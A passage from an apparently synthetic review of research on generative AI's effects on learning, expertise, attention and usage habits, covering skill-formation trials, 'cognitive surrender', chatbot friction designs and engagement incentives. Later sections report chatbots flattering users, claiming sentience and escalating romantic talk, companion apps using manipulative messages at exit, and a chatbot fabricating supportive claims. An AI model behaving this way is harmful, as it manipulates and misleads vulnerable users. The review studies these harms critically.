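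The version that gave hints largely prevented this loss. This result is better evidence than the table above because it cannot be due to keener students choosing that version. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have concluded that the ordinary chatbot was helping.

### Learning a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers about 35 minutes to complete a task using an unfamiliar Python library (a collection of ready-made code). They randomly assigned which developers could use an AI assistant. According to Riva and colleagues, those who could use it scored about 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who could not.

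The effect was large (*d* = 0.74), but 52 people are too few to measure it precisely. If the two groups were equal in size, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. Developers who asked the assistant to explain its code did better on the quiz than those who only had it write or repair the code. As in the fraction trial, participants chose how to use the assistant, so the explanations may not have caused the higher scores.

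Most adults learned fractions at school, so a poor score in the fractions study after a few minutes with AI is unlikely to mean that they had lost the skill. The developers in this study had never learned the library, so the risk for them was never-skilling. A developer could finish the task with working code and still not understand it well enough to find a mistake.

Some losses may last longer. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by André Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework still performed worse later.

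### Experiments in which people learned more

Contractor and Reyes got the opposite result with an ordinary chatbot in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. They randomly assigned the students to rooms where AI was either allowed or forbidden. Where it was allowed, ChatGPT was already open on every computer, and about 70% of the students used it.

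Everyone then answered five questions without help. Those who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the controls, who averaged 56.3%.

The students came back about a week later, not knowing they would be tested again. Those who had been allowed AI were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations), and graders rated their new, unaided essays 0.24 standard deviations higher. Neither difference quite reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a lasting gain is likely but not certain.

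Cheating may explain part of the immediate gain. Students who had been allowed AI were more likely to admit breaking the rules of the first test. Excluding everyone who admitted this reduces the effect to 0.15, while excluding only those whom staff saw doing so leaves it at 0.24. Nobody appears to have broken the rules of the second test a week later, so cheating on that test cannot explain the remaining advantage.

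ChatGPT may have helped because it let students spend their time differently. Both groups worked for about the same time, but students with AI spent a little less of it writing and a little more reading and searching. They used the chatbot most often to explain concepts. They also enjoyed the work more, which might make people willing to study for longer, although this experiment limited how long they could.

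These students also showed no sign of the false wisdom that Thamus feared. They rated their own knowledge no higher than the controls rated theirs, even though they did better on the test. The controls, however, overestimated the benefit of AI. On average, they guessed that having it would have raised their scores on the later test by 25.5 points, more than six times the effect that Contractor and Reyes measured.

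Not everyone seems to have benefited. Contractor and Reyes read the chat logs and classified 9% of the AI users as having let the chatbot do the work. Graders rated these students' first essays 1.5 standard deviations above the controls' essays, but the advantage had vanished a week later, as one would expect if a chatbot had written the first essays. However, this group was only about seven people, and they chose to use AI in this way.

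An AI tutor can also teach better than a good lesson in class. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin and colleagues studied 194 undergraduates in a physics course. Each student had one lesson with an AI tutor and one in an active-learning class, where students work on problems instead of only listening. Riva and colleagues report that students learned more with the tutor, and in less time.

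The experiment compared each student's results under both conditions, so differences in talent between students matter much less. However, the tutor followed teaching principles that an ordinary chatbot may not, and the researchers tested students straight after each lesson. The experiment shows that AI can teach well, but not that students will learn well from whichever chatbot they use.

People can learn from AI without having a conversation with it. In experiments on writing cover letters, Lira (2025) found that people who practised with an AI tool put in less effort than people who practised alone, but wrote better letters without the tool a day later. In a second experiment, people who only saw a letter written by AI, which they could not edit, did as well as those who used the tool, so a good example may have been enough.

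A study of 5,172 customer-support agents found that an AI assistant helped them resolve 15% more problems per hour. Riva and colleagues report that agents kept part of this improvement when the system went down, which suggests that they had learned from its advice. The study covered only one firm and one kind of work.

Losses are therefore not the usual result. Contractor and Reyes averaged 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of 0.08 to 0.29. But many researchers tested specially designed tutors, and an average across such different tools is weak evidence of what will happen to a student who pastes homework questions into a chatbot.

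### What brain recordings can show

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), the best-known study of how AI affects the mind, measured brain activity as well as performance. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, and recorded their brains' electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). Activity at different places on the scalp was most closely coordinated in people writing without tools and least closely in ChatGPT users.

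This is hardly surprising, because composing an essay and supervising a chatbot are different activities. Measurements taken while people use a chatbot don't show whether they could still write an essay without one, just as a person's heart rate in a lift doesn't show whether they could still climb the stairs.

The more relevant evidence comes from a later session in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it. Their brain activity was still less closely coordinated than that of people who had written without tools from the start. But only 18 people took part in this session, about half of whom had previously used ChatGPT, so one or two unusual recordings could change the average considerably. The former ChatGPT users were also writing unaided for the first time in the study, whereas the comparison group had already practised it.

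EEG measures the timing of brain activity precisely, but it cannot show whether someone has lost an ability. As with the brain scans that Eliav cites, weaker coordination may only mean that people were trying less hard or found the task easier. The term "cognitive debt" in the study's subtitle suggests harm that builds up and appears later, but one session with about nine people cannot establish that.

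### Can experts lose their skills?

The experiments on students mostly concern skills that people are still learning. Evidence on deskilling among experts is scarcer, and the most striking example comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Some clinics now use AI to mark possible growths on the screen. This AI is not generative, but it similarly takes over part of a skilled task.

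Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, 795 before their clinics introduced it and 648 afterwards. According to Riva and colleagues, doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of growth, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

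A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the study was observational, so AI may not have caused it. Once clinics had AI, doctors may have used it for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, in which case the patients examined without it would have had fewer. Workloads or staffing might also have changed over the same period, and the study had no comparison group of clinics that never introduced AI.

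Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have been just as able to recognise adenomas but searched less carefully without AI because they had got used to waiting for a mark on the screen. A few weeks without AI might reverse this change in attention. Whether attention or ability had declined would make no difference to a patient whose adenoma the doctor missed, but it would affect what kind of retraining doctors need.

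*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (2026), by the MIT economist David Autor and six Google employees, describes a randomised experiment with 133 patent lawyers that had different results. Two thirds of the lawyers received an AI drafting assistant for three months (Lichtenberg, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, 2026). Patent attorneys from another firm graded everyone's drafts without knowing who had used AI. Drafts written with AI were 0.34 standard deviations better after 10 days and 0.38 better after 90 (Nordqvist, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, 2026).

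At the end of the experiment, all the lawyers had to correct a flawed patent application without AI. A single badly chosen word, such as "essential", can narrow a patent's protection, so the task tested judgement as well as writing. Among lawyers with at least seven years' experience, those who had used AI scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who had not, according to Park's (2026) Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*.

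Junior lawyers gained more than their seniors when drafting with AI, but showed no average gain without it. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that high and low scores were both more common among them than among juniors who had not used AI. Autor told Lichtenberg that AI seems to be "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", because only people who already understood the work improved their underlying skills.

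This is plausible. An experienced lawyer who disagrees with a suggestion can work out why, and may learn from the disagreement. A beginner may not notice anything to disagree with, like the pupil who accepts £2,680 as a fifth of £1,340.

But the experiment provides very little evidence about beginners. Park reports that only 24 junior lawyers completed the final task, and seven of them were controls. With groups of 17 and seven, the margin of error is roughly 0.9 standard deviations in either direction, so the true effect on junior lawyers could have been as good as the effect on their seniors or a serious loss. Seven controls are also far too few to show how much scores normally vary.

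About a third of each group did not finish the experiment, which is less worrying than if the dropout had been uneven. Google supplied the tool and paid for the study, and the law firms work for Google. Blind grading makes it less likely that these ties affected the scores, and the researchers had registered their plans in advance.

The results for doctors and lawyers don't necessarily conflict. The colonoscopy system helped doctors spot growths, which they then had to do alone. The lawyers' assistant helped them write, but they later had to find faults in someone else's writing. Using AI every day may even have given the lawyers more practice at finding faults, since they had to decide which of its suggestions to accept.

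### What separates losses from gains

The best evidence on why results differ comes from experiments that steer people towards different ways of using the same AI tool. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, including the one by Bastani and colleagues, and in four of them the steering raised later test scores. Withholding answers raised scores by 0.18 standard deviations, written guidance by 0.22, and requiring students to take notes by about 0.13. Leading students through a structured sequence of prompts raised scores by 0.78, but this effect is so much larger than the others that it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

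In one of the two exceptions, students gained no more knowledge from a tutor that guided them step by step than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the other, written guidance made students less likely to paste in whole questions but did not improve their exam results. Stopping people from copying is therefore not enough, because they have to do something useful instead.

This fits the distinction between offloading a task and offloading practice. Liu's participants could get the chatbot to do the sums they would later have to do alone. At Middlebury, a student could have ChatGPT write part of the essay and still spend half an hour reading about gene editing, the subject of the test. A test of how well students write after a year of delegating their essays might have had a very different result.

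Time matters for a similar reason. The Middlebury students all had the same 35 minutes, so those who saved time on writing could spend it reading. At home, they could have finished early and watched a film. Contractor and Reyes describe a study of Chinese secondary-school students in which AI users who finished their homework fastest accounted for most of the loss in exam scores. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI scored just as well as those students. The fast finishers may have been less interested in school, but people probably also learn less when they spend less time on the work.

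People also need a reason to learn. Liu and colleagues paid everyone the same, however many problems they solved. Contractor and Reyes told students that they would have to demonstrate their understanding, and gave them lottery tickets for correct answers. A student who expects a test has more reason to ask a chatbot for an explanation than someone who only wants to finish an online survey. No experiment has changed this incentive while keeping everything else the same, so we can only guess how much it matters.

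Prior skill probably matters too, but the evidence is mixed. In the patent study, only experienced lawyers improved on average. However, Contractor and Reyes mention an experiment in which adults with less education kept some of their gains on a later task without AI. A beginner may learn a great deal from a clear explanation or a good example but almost nothing from a finished answer. Whether beginners can safely hand a task to AI may therefore depend on whether later learning builds on it, as algebra builds on fractions.

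### What a study lasting months would need to measure

A longer study would have to randomly assign how people use AI, not only whether they have it. For example, trainee accountants could spend six months with a chatbot that gives complete answers, with one that gives hints and asks them to try first, or with none. Riva and colleagues recommend a similar comparison, with tests held some time after the help ends that include new kinds of problem. New problems matter because someone who has memorised how to complete one tax form without understanding the principle may be unable to adapt when the rules change.

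The researchers should test everyone without AI at the beginning and several times afterwards. The registration of the patent trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes lawyers drafting and critiquing documents on two occasions three months apart, but the published summaries give results for unaided reviewing only at the end. Two measurements would show whether junior lawyers had stayed the same, improved as much as they would have anyway, or become worse. The tests should not come just after people lose access to a chatbot, because annoyance or a sudden change of routine could lower their scores.

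Researchers would need to separate ability from persistence. They could pay a randomly chosen half of the participants for correct answers, which would also help in comparing generations, and record how long everyone works on a problem before giving up. They could also test sustained attention, since a person could forget how to divide fractions and still concentrate well.

Measuring how quickly people recover would be just as useful. After the six months, everyone could practise without AI for two weeks and take another test. An experienced accountant whose skills were rusty should improve quickly, but a trainee who never learned them would need much longer. A study that ended on the day AI was taken away could not tell the two apart.

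Keeping the groups different for six months would be hard, since people in the control group could use a chatbot at home. If half of them used it as much as the AI group did, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would look like 0.1. Researchers could track AI use in both groups with logs or regular questions. They could also record what people did with the time they saved, which might matter more than how many questions they asked the chatbot.

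Such a study would need far more people than most of the experiments so far. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would again take about 400 people per group, or nearly 600 if a third drop out, as they did in the patent trial. Testing whether the effect differs by that much between beginners and experts would take roughly four times as many. That would be difficult for a single law firm or college, but a large employer or school system could do it by introducing an AI tool to randomly chosen offices or classes first. This design would need somewhat more people, because those in the same office or class tend to resemble each other.

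## Where does attention go when people use generative AI?

Testing people once they no longer have a chatbot shows what they learned, but not what they were attending to while they used it. Someone waiting for an answer might plan the next question, doubt the last reply or pick up their phone. These differences could help explain why only some people learn from AI.

Researchers have rarely measured attention directly during AI use, for example by tracking people's eyes, asking at random moments what they are thinking about, or having them respond to occasional signals as a second task. The closest studies record brain activity, and their results conflict. *How AI Affects Your Brain According to the Studies* (Romero, 2026) describes an experiment in which 64 design students wore EEG sensors. Those who worked with AI tools showed higher concentration than those who used traditional software.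 In the MIT essay study, however, ChatGPT users showed less coordinated brain activity than people writing alone. Most other evidence is indirect and concerns whether people catch mistakes, what they remember and how long they keep chatting.

### Do people check the answers?

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Respondents described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically during 59% of them. They usually found mental work easier with AI, but less often when they were evaluating quality. They reported less effort in 79% of the relevant examples for understanding and organising ideas, compared with 55% for evaluating quality.

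Some of the effort they saved on finding information went into verifying it. One lawyer said that AI tended to make up information that agreed with whatever point he was making, so he had to spend time checking it by hand. In their written answers, 114 people mentioned comparing AI's output with outside sources, and 23 mentioned checking the sources it cited. More people may have done these things without mentioning them.

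People reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task, and more when they were more confident in their own ability. Some said they skipped checking because the task was trivial or they had no time. A sales representative with a daily quota said he used AI to save time and had little time to think about the result.

These are self-reports, and people cannot report a mistake they never noticed. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that "less effort" could mean either that people thought less or that they thought just as much with better support.

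In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people catch AI's mistakes on problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Shaw and Nave gave similar problems to 1,372 people in three experiments. Participants with AI could consult a version of ChatGPT that had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others.

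In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone strategically delegates part of a task but keeps judging the result.

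| Condition | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No AI | 46% |
| AI available and right | 71% |
| AI available and wrong | 32% |

The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without it. A better measure is the drop in accuracy from 46% to 32%. If the chatbot had no effect on people who didn't open it, a wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points when people consulted it, which is still a large effect.

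Someone who follows a wrong answer may have been paying attention. A person who studied the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, just like someone who copied the answer without reading it. Copying can also be sensible. People with access to the chatbot solved about 51% of the problems on average, slightly more than people without it, even though it was wrong about half the time. Someone who usually gets such problems wrong would do well to copy every answer from a chatbot that is right nine times out of ten.

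People's increased confidence is harder to defend. Those with AI were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for those without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers, and people who feel this sure have little reason to check.

### What helps people catch mistakes?

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received from the chatbot, compared with 20% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. But their accuracy was still only 46% on problems where the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64% on a problem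 they had to do without it.

Time pressure did not clearly make people more likely to follow a chatbot's wrong answers. In the second experiment, people with 30 seconds per problem followed 72% of them, and people with unlimited time followed 75%. The deadline made people worse at solving problems alone, so they had more to gain from the chatbot when it was right.

The third experiment combined money with feedback, so it cannot show which of them helped. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of feedback on its own. People discussed five questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each. In the early conversations, some chatbots consistently argued for the right answer and others for the wrong one.

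When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful chatbot more. It persuaded them 67% of the time, and the unhelpful one 21%. When people weren't told the right answer, the unhelpful chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, but this difference was not reliable. Outside an experiment, people often don't find out whether a chatbot's advice was right, or find out only months later.

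The experiments also suggest that attention is not enough. The participants had spent several minutes discussing each question, but they often lacked the knowledge to spot a false argument. In an earlier trial of these two-option questions, people answered only 47% correctly.

*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) reports the survey of 666 people that Eliav and Riva and colleagues cite. People who used AI tools more had poorer critical thinking, and their tendency to offload mental work helped explain the link. The survey measured critical thinking with both self-assessments and performance tests, according to PsyPost's *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading*. In September 2025 the journal published Gerlich's *Correction* (2025), which concerns an error in a table.

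The bigger problem is that the survey is correlational, and people who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more. Shaw and Nave's first experiment supports this explanation, since the less people enjoyed such thinking, the more often they consulted the chatbot.

### Reading answers instead of sources

A search engine usually offers several pages, and the reader has to decide which to open and whether to believe them. A chatbot can give a single answer instead. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* argues that fluent, confident answers make people more willing to rely on AI and less likely to check for themselves. One participant in Lee's survey said that visiting even a couple of websites took longer than asking a chatbot.

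Whether people lose anything by reading a summary depends on what they would otherwise have read. A good summary may be better than skimming ten pages, but it is a poor substitute for a long article they would have read closely. A fall in website visits would therefore not prove that people were paying less attention to what they read. Researchers would need to know how long people spent on each page and what they understood.

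Some evidence suggests that easier searching leads to shallower thinking. Romero describes a 2024 experiment with 91 people in which those who used a chatbot found the work less demanding but produced poorer reasoning and arguments. A chatbot's answer can also affect what people look at next. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, cite a study by Zhi and colleagues in which early access to AI could anchor which information and positions people later considered. For example, if a chatbot's first answer about nuclear power is mostly about cost, a student may keep reading about cost and never look into safety.

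People may also pay less attention to text they produce with AI. Chen and Gero had 24 people write several paragraphs of 50 to 80 words, some alone and some with a chatbot, then asked them to recall what they had written. On a scale from 0 to 1, their recall averaged 0.88 for paragraphs written alone and 0.38 for those written with an ordinary chatbot. These scores don't measure attention alone, because people may find their own ideas and wording easier to remember even if they read both texts equally carefully.

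The way an answer appears on the screen can affect how people judge it. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used data from a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Some answers appeared gradually as the AI wrote them, while others were stored copies that appeared all at once. Averaged over 265 texts, the same answer won 57% of decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Visitors also called the same answer incorrect more often when it appeared all at once.

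One possible explanation is that people read an answer more closely when it appears gradually and skim it when it appears all at once. Another is that they credit the chatbot for the work it appears to be doing. In either case, visitors were judging something besides the text. The votes don't show which explanation is right, but eye tracking could.

### Supervising AI agents

AI agents can carry out long tasks with little help, such as writing and testing a program. Their users set the goal, wait, answer occasional questions and review the result. Lee and colleagues found an early form of this change among chatbot users, whose work was shifting from doing tasks to "task stewardship." Stewardship includes turning a goal into instructions, steering the AI and judging whether its work is good enough, and the user remains responsible for the result.

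The survey asked about effort on individual tasks, so it cannot show how tiring it is to supervise several agents all day. Measuring that would require logs of interruptions, repeated ratings of fatigue and tests of attention before and after work. Older research on attention suggests three likely difficulties.

The first demand on attention is switching between tasks. Suppose someone supervises four agents, each of which needs a decision every 20 minutes on average. A request will arrive about every five minutes, and the user will have to remember what that agent was doing before answering. The office workers González and Mark observed typically spent about 12 minutes on one project before switching. So an agent that saves hours of typing could still break up the time its user has for other work. Holding questions until an agreed time would reduce this problem, but the agents might sit idle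 while they waited.

Waiting could also scatter attention. Chen and colleagues found that each time the wait in a chatbot's first exchange doubled, visitors to the French website were 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question. The data don't show what the visitors did instead. Someone waiting half an hour for an agent might read a report, or might check messages every minute, which would add to the switching that worries Mark.

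The third difficulty is noticing rare errors. If an agent makes one serious mistake in every 100 pieces of work, and each piece takes five minutes to review, a reviewer will come across one such mistake every eight hours or so on average. Mackworth's clock-watching volunteers had a similar problem, and their performance slipped after half an hour. Reviewing an agent's work is more varied than watching a clock, so people may not tire as quickly. But reviewers of a more reliable agent have fewer mistakes to find, which could make it harder to stay alert.

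Some evidence suggests that even experts can overlook things when AI makes the first suggestion. Chen and Gero cite a study by Choi and colleagues in which expert annotators, who sort material into categories, worked more than twice as fast with AI suggestions. However, their decisions moved towards the AI's, and they overlooked several rare but important concepts. Experts who start with a suggestion may only check whether it looks right, rather than work out for themselves what the material contains.

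Lee and colleagues connect this with an older problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation. When a machine takes over routine work, people are left to handle the exceptions without the practice that the routine work would have given them. According to Akgun and Toker, Simkute and colleagues trace the risks of generative AI to how people work with it, including too little feedback and disrupted sequences of tasks. If so, better design could help. For example, an agent could show its reasoning where a mistake would matter most, instead of asking its user to approve every step.

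### Time, habit and business incentives

Many people already spend time using chatbots. Jones and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that more than 700 million people used ChatGPT every week. Romero reports a Pew survey from the same year in which 64% of American teenagers used chatbots and 30% used them daily.

The number of people who use AI for company is harder to estimate, and survey results evidently depend on the question asked. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 16% of American adults had used AI for social companionship. In one survey of American teenagers, 52% reported regularly using AI for companionship, but in another only 13% reported using generative AI for emotional support. The AI company Anthropic estimated that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, were for purposes such as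 emotional support, advice and companionship.

People can use a chatbot every day without doing so out of habit. One student may deliberately open it for every assignment, while another opens it automatically at the first difficult sentence. Usage surveys don't distinguish between the two. Researchers could tell them apart by recording what people were doing just before they opened a chatbot and whether they had tried the task first.

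Whether chatbot companies have the same incentives as social media companies depends partly on how they earn money. A chatbot that carries advertisements can show more of them in a longer conversation, which resembles the incentive that Carr saw in links and clicks. With a flat monthly fee, each extra message uses computing power without directly bringing in revenue. But regular users are probably more likely to renew, so the company still has a reason to encourage frequent visits. A target for daily users or messages could have a similar effect even without advertising.

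Feeds of AI-generated video resemble social media more than chatbots do. They can offer endless short clips and earn more from advertising when people watch longer. The research on short videos therefore applies to them fairly directly, with the same doubts about cause and effect. AI could also make it cheap to produce clips for very narrow tastes, which might make the feeds harder to leave.

Centre for Future Generations points to suggested prompts and follow-up questions as ways that chatbots prolong use. Both save users the effort of deciding what to ask next. A follow-up question can be useful, as when a chatbot asks about allergies before suggesting a recipe, but it can also add ten minutes of conversation after the task is finished. To tell whether these features serve users, a company could randomly remove them for some people and then ask both groups whether they got what they came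 for, since counting messages would only show that people had continued.

Moore and colleagues compared how long chatbot conversations continued after different kinds of message, allowing for how far into the conversation each message came. They analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. An AI model labelled the messages, and in a sample its labels agreed with those of human reviewers about 78% of the time.

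Conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. They also tended to continue longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient or described the user's ideas as hugely important. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages.

These messages may have kept people talking, but people who were already absorbed in a conversation may also have been more likely to declare their love. The sample was also highly selected, since many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. The results therefore cannot show how common such conversations are, or whether flattery would prolong an ordinary conversation about a spreadsheet, but they identify features that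 companies could test in a broader group of users.

A four-week trial with 981 people comes closer to ordinary use. According to Romero, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The trial randomly assigned people to text or voice and to a type of conversation, but not to an amount of daily use, so the link with daily use is a correlation. Lonely people may have chosen to talk to it more.

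Moore and colleagues note that providers often say they do not try to maximise the time people spend with their chatbots, but they also cite research in which companion apps used emotionally manipulative messages when people tried to leave. Even without a target for time, a company that trains a chatbot to give answers users rate highly could end up with one that flatters them. In Jones's experiments, flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion.

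### Could AI save attention?

AI could also reduce the demands on people's attention. An assistant that passed on only urgent messages might have some of the same benefits as delivering notifications in batches. The office workers in Mark's study stayed in each computer window for longer without email, and an AI filter might have the same effect without making people miss important messages.

The saving would depend on how much people trusted the filter. Suppose someone receives 60 messages a day and spends 30 seconds on each, or half an hour in all. A summary that takes five minutes to read would save 25 minutes. But if the person worries that it has left something out and opens half the messages anyway, the saving falls to ten minutes. A filter that sends its own alerts throughout the day might save no attention, even if it reduces reading time.

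AI could also free attention by taking over chores, as long as people don't fill the time with more chores. In Lee's survey, 129 people mentioned that AI made it easier to create things such as documents, emails and code, but the survey did not track what they did with any time they saved. A good trial would randomly give some workers an AI assistant for email and scheduling, then record how long they spent on demanding work without interruption and how long they spent correcting the assistant.

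Other designs make AI slightly harder to use so that people keep thinking. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures such as making people wait before they saw the AI's answer reduced overreliance more than explanations did. In the study by Zhi and colleagues, starting a task without AI could also support better critical thinking, provided people had enough time.

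Chen and Gero tested six such designs with the 24 people who wrote short paragraphs. One design required a prompt of at least 20 words and gave a reply about half as long as the prompt. Another asked users to draft their own answer first. A third showed the reply only while users held down four keys, and a fourth removed it after 15 seconds. The fifth gave only one sentence at a time, and the sixth replied only with questions.

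All six designs made people feel more ownership of their writing than an ordinary chatbot did, and most also helped them remember it. The chatbot that only asked questions improved recall the most, raising the average score from 0.38 to 0.78. Requiring people to draft an answer first did not improve recall, although several participants liked being asked for their own ideas.

However, all six designs took longer on average than writing without AI, and none led to better recall than the 0.88 people achieved alone. Someone who wants to remember what they write would do better to work without AI on a short paragraph that needs no research. Friction might be more worthwhile on longer tasks, where AI can supply information the writer lacks.

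Two participants worked harder than they would have with an ordinary chatbot, but some of their attention went to the interface instead of the writing. One said that when the reply disappeared, they became occupied with the sudden loss of information rather than developing their ideas. The other got past the 20-word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters.

A more ambitious approach is to adjust the chatbot to the user's attention. Romero describes NeuroChat, a prototype that monitors brain activity through EEG and changes its responses when the user seems to be losing interest. In a study of 24 people, users were more engaged with NeuroChat than with a standard chatbot, according to both the EEG and their own reports, but they didn't learn more in the short term.

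## How far do past technologies predict the effects of AI?

Riva and colleagues note that most research on generative AI measures individuals over minutes to weeks, so predicting its effects over decades requires reasoning partly from older technologies. For example, drivers who follow GPS directions may learn less about a city because the device chooses the turns. Similarly, students may learn less about how to argue if a chatbot chooses the arguments in their essays. The general argument is that if an older technology had an effect through some mechanism, and AI shares that mechanism, then AI will have the same effect.

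### How the comparison can fail

Some predictions about AI may rest on past effects that never existed. *Brain Drain* reported that having a silent phone nearby reduces people's working memory, but later research suggests that it does so slightly or not at all. The paper is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot left open in another window would have this effect.

A real effect may also have a different cause from the one people assume. Most pupils who used calculators kept their arithmetic skills. If this happened because using a calculator doesn't interfere with learning, chatbots should be fairly safe in schools too. But if it happened because teachers kept setting exercises to be done by hand, pupils may learn less in any subject where they can do all their practice with a chatbot. We cannot tell from the calculator studies which explanation is right.

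AI may affect people through the same mechanism as an earlier technology only in some uses. Phones mainly harm performance by interrupting people, whereas an ordinary chatbot waits until someone types. An agent that sends an alert whenever it needs a decision is more like a phone. Riva and colleagues also note that the same model can replace practice or support it, depending on its design and how people use it.

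Even when the mechanism is the same, other differences, such as the age of the users, can reverse the result. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, describe a 2005 study by Zimmerman and Christakis that followed children who watched television. Viewing before the age of three predicted poorer reading and short-term memory, while viewing between three and five predicted slightly better results on both. The study was observational, so family differences may explain some of this. But if the effects of television differ between toddlers and slightly older children, it would be rash to use them to predict how chatbots will affect adults.

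Because these doubts accumulate, an argument can be more likely to fail than to hold even when each step is likely. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a past effect was real, 80% sure of its mechanism, 80% sure that AI shares the mechanism, and 80% sure that nothing else outweighs it. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps hold, the probability that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The probability of harm could be higher, because AI could cause the same harm in some other way.

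### Six technologies compared

The table compares typical uses of each technology, and most of the entries have exceptions.

| Technology | What mental work does it take over? | Does it interrupt? | Does its maker earn from time spent? | Does it adapt to the user? | Do people meet it before learning the skill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast media | Little, apart from picturing a story | Rarely | Yes, if advertising pays for it | No | Often, since children watch before they can read |
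| Smartphones and feeds | Remembering dates and numbers; choosing what to look at next | Yes | Yes, for apps with advertising | Yes, especially feeds | Often, if children get phones early |
| Search engines | Storing and finding facts | No | Partly, but more from clicks | Slightly | Sometimes |
| School calculators | Arithmetic | No | No | No | Yes, but schools also teach written methods |
| Satellite navigation | Choosing turns and tracking position | Only to give directions | Mostly no | To location more than to the person | Increasingly |
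| Generative AI | Any of the above, plus reasoning and writing | Chatbots rarely, agents more often | Partly | Yes | Pupils often do, but most of today's adults did not |

No earlier technology matches generative AI in every column, so the best guide depends on what people are using AI for.

Search engines are the best guide to what happens when people ask a chatbot for facts. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about four in ten American adults use chatbots to search for information. The experiments on search suggest that these people will remember less of what they can look up again and overrate what they know, without necessarily becoming worse at memorising. But looking up facts is only part of how people use AI. According to Tech Digest, an analysis of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations found that 24% were for looking for information in July 2025,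 up from 14% a year earlier. Practical guidance and writing together made up another 53%.

For homework, calculators are a better guide, because pupils use both calculators and chatbots while they are still learning. But the comparison is reassuring only if pupils also practise without the tool. A school can make pupils do long division by hand in class, but a pupil who writes every essay at home with a chatbot may get no equivalent practice in writing.

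Adults who delegate work they already know how to do are more like drivers with GPS, because neither group has to practise without the tool. Gottfried and colleagues found in a survey that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work. These adults may lose more practice than drivers do, because drivers tend to rely on GPS less on familiar routes, while office workers may have chatbots write the kinds of email they write most often.

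AI companions and feeds of AI-generated video are most like social media. One in ten adults in the same survey used chatbots for emotional support. The comparison with social media will fit better if chatbots come to rely on advertising. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reported on 3 December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom more than 100 million paid, so roughly eleven in twelve do not pay. Webrazzi's *OpenAI açkladı* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans new advertising formats for search.

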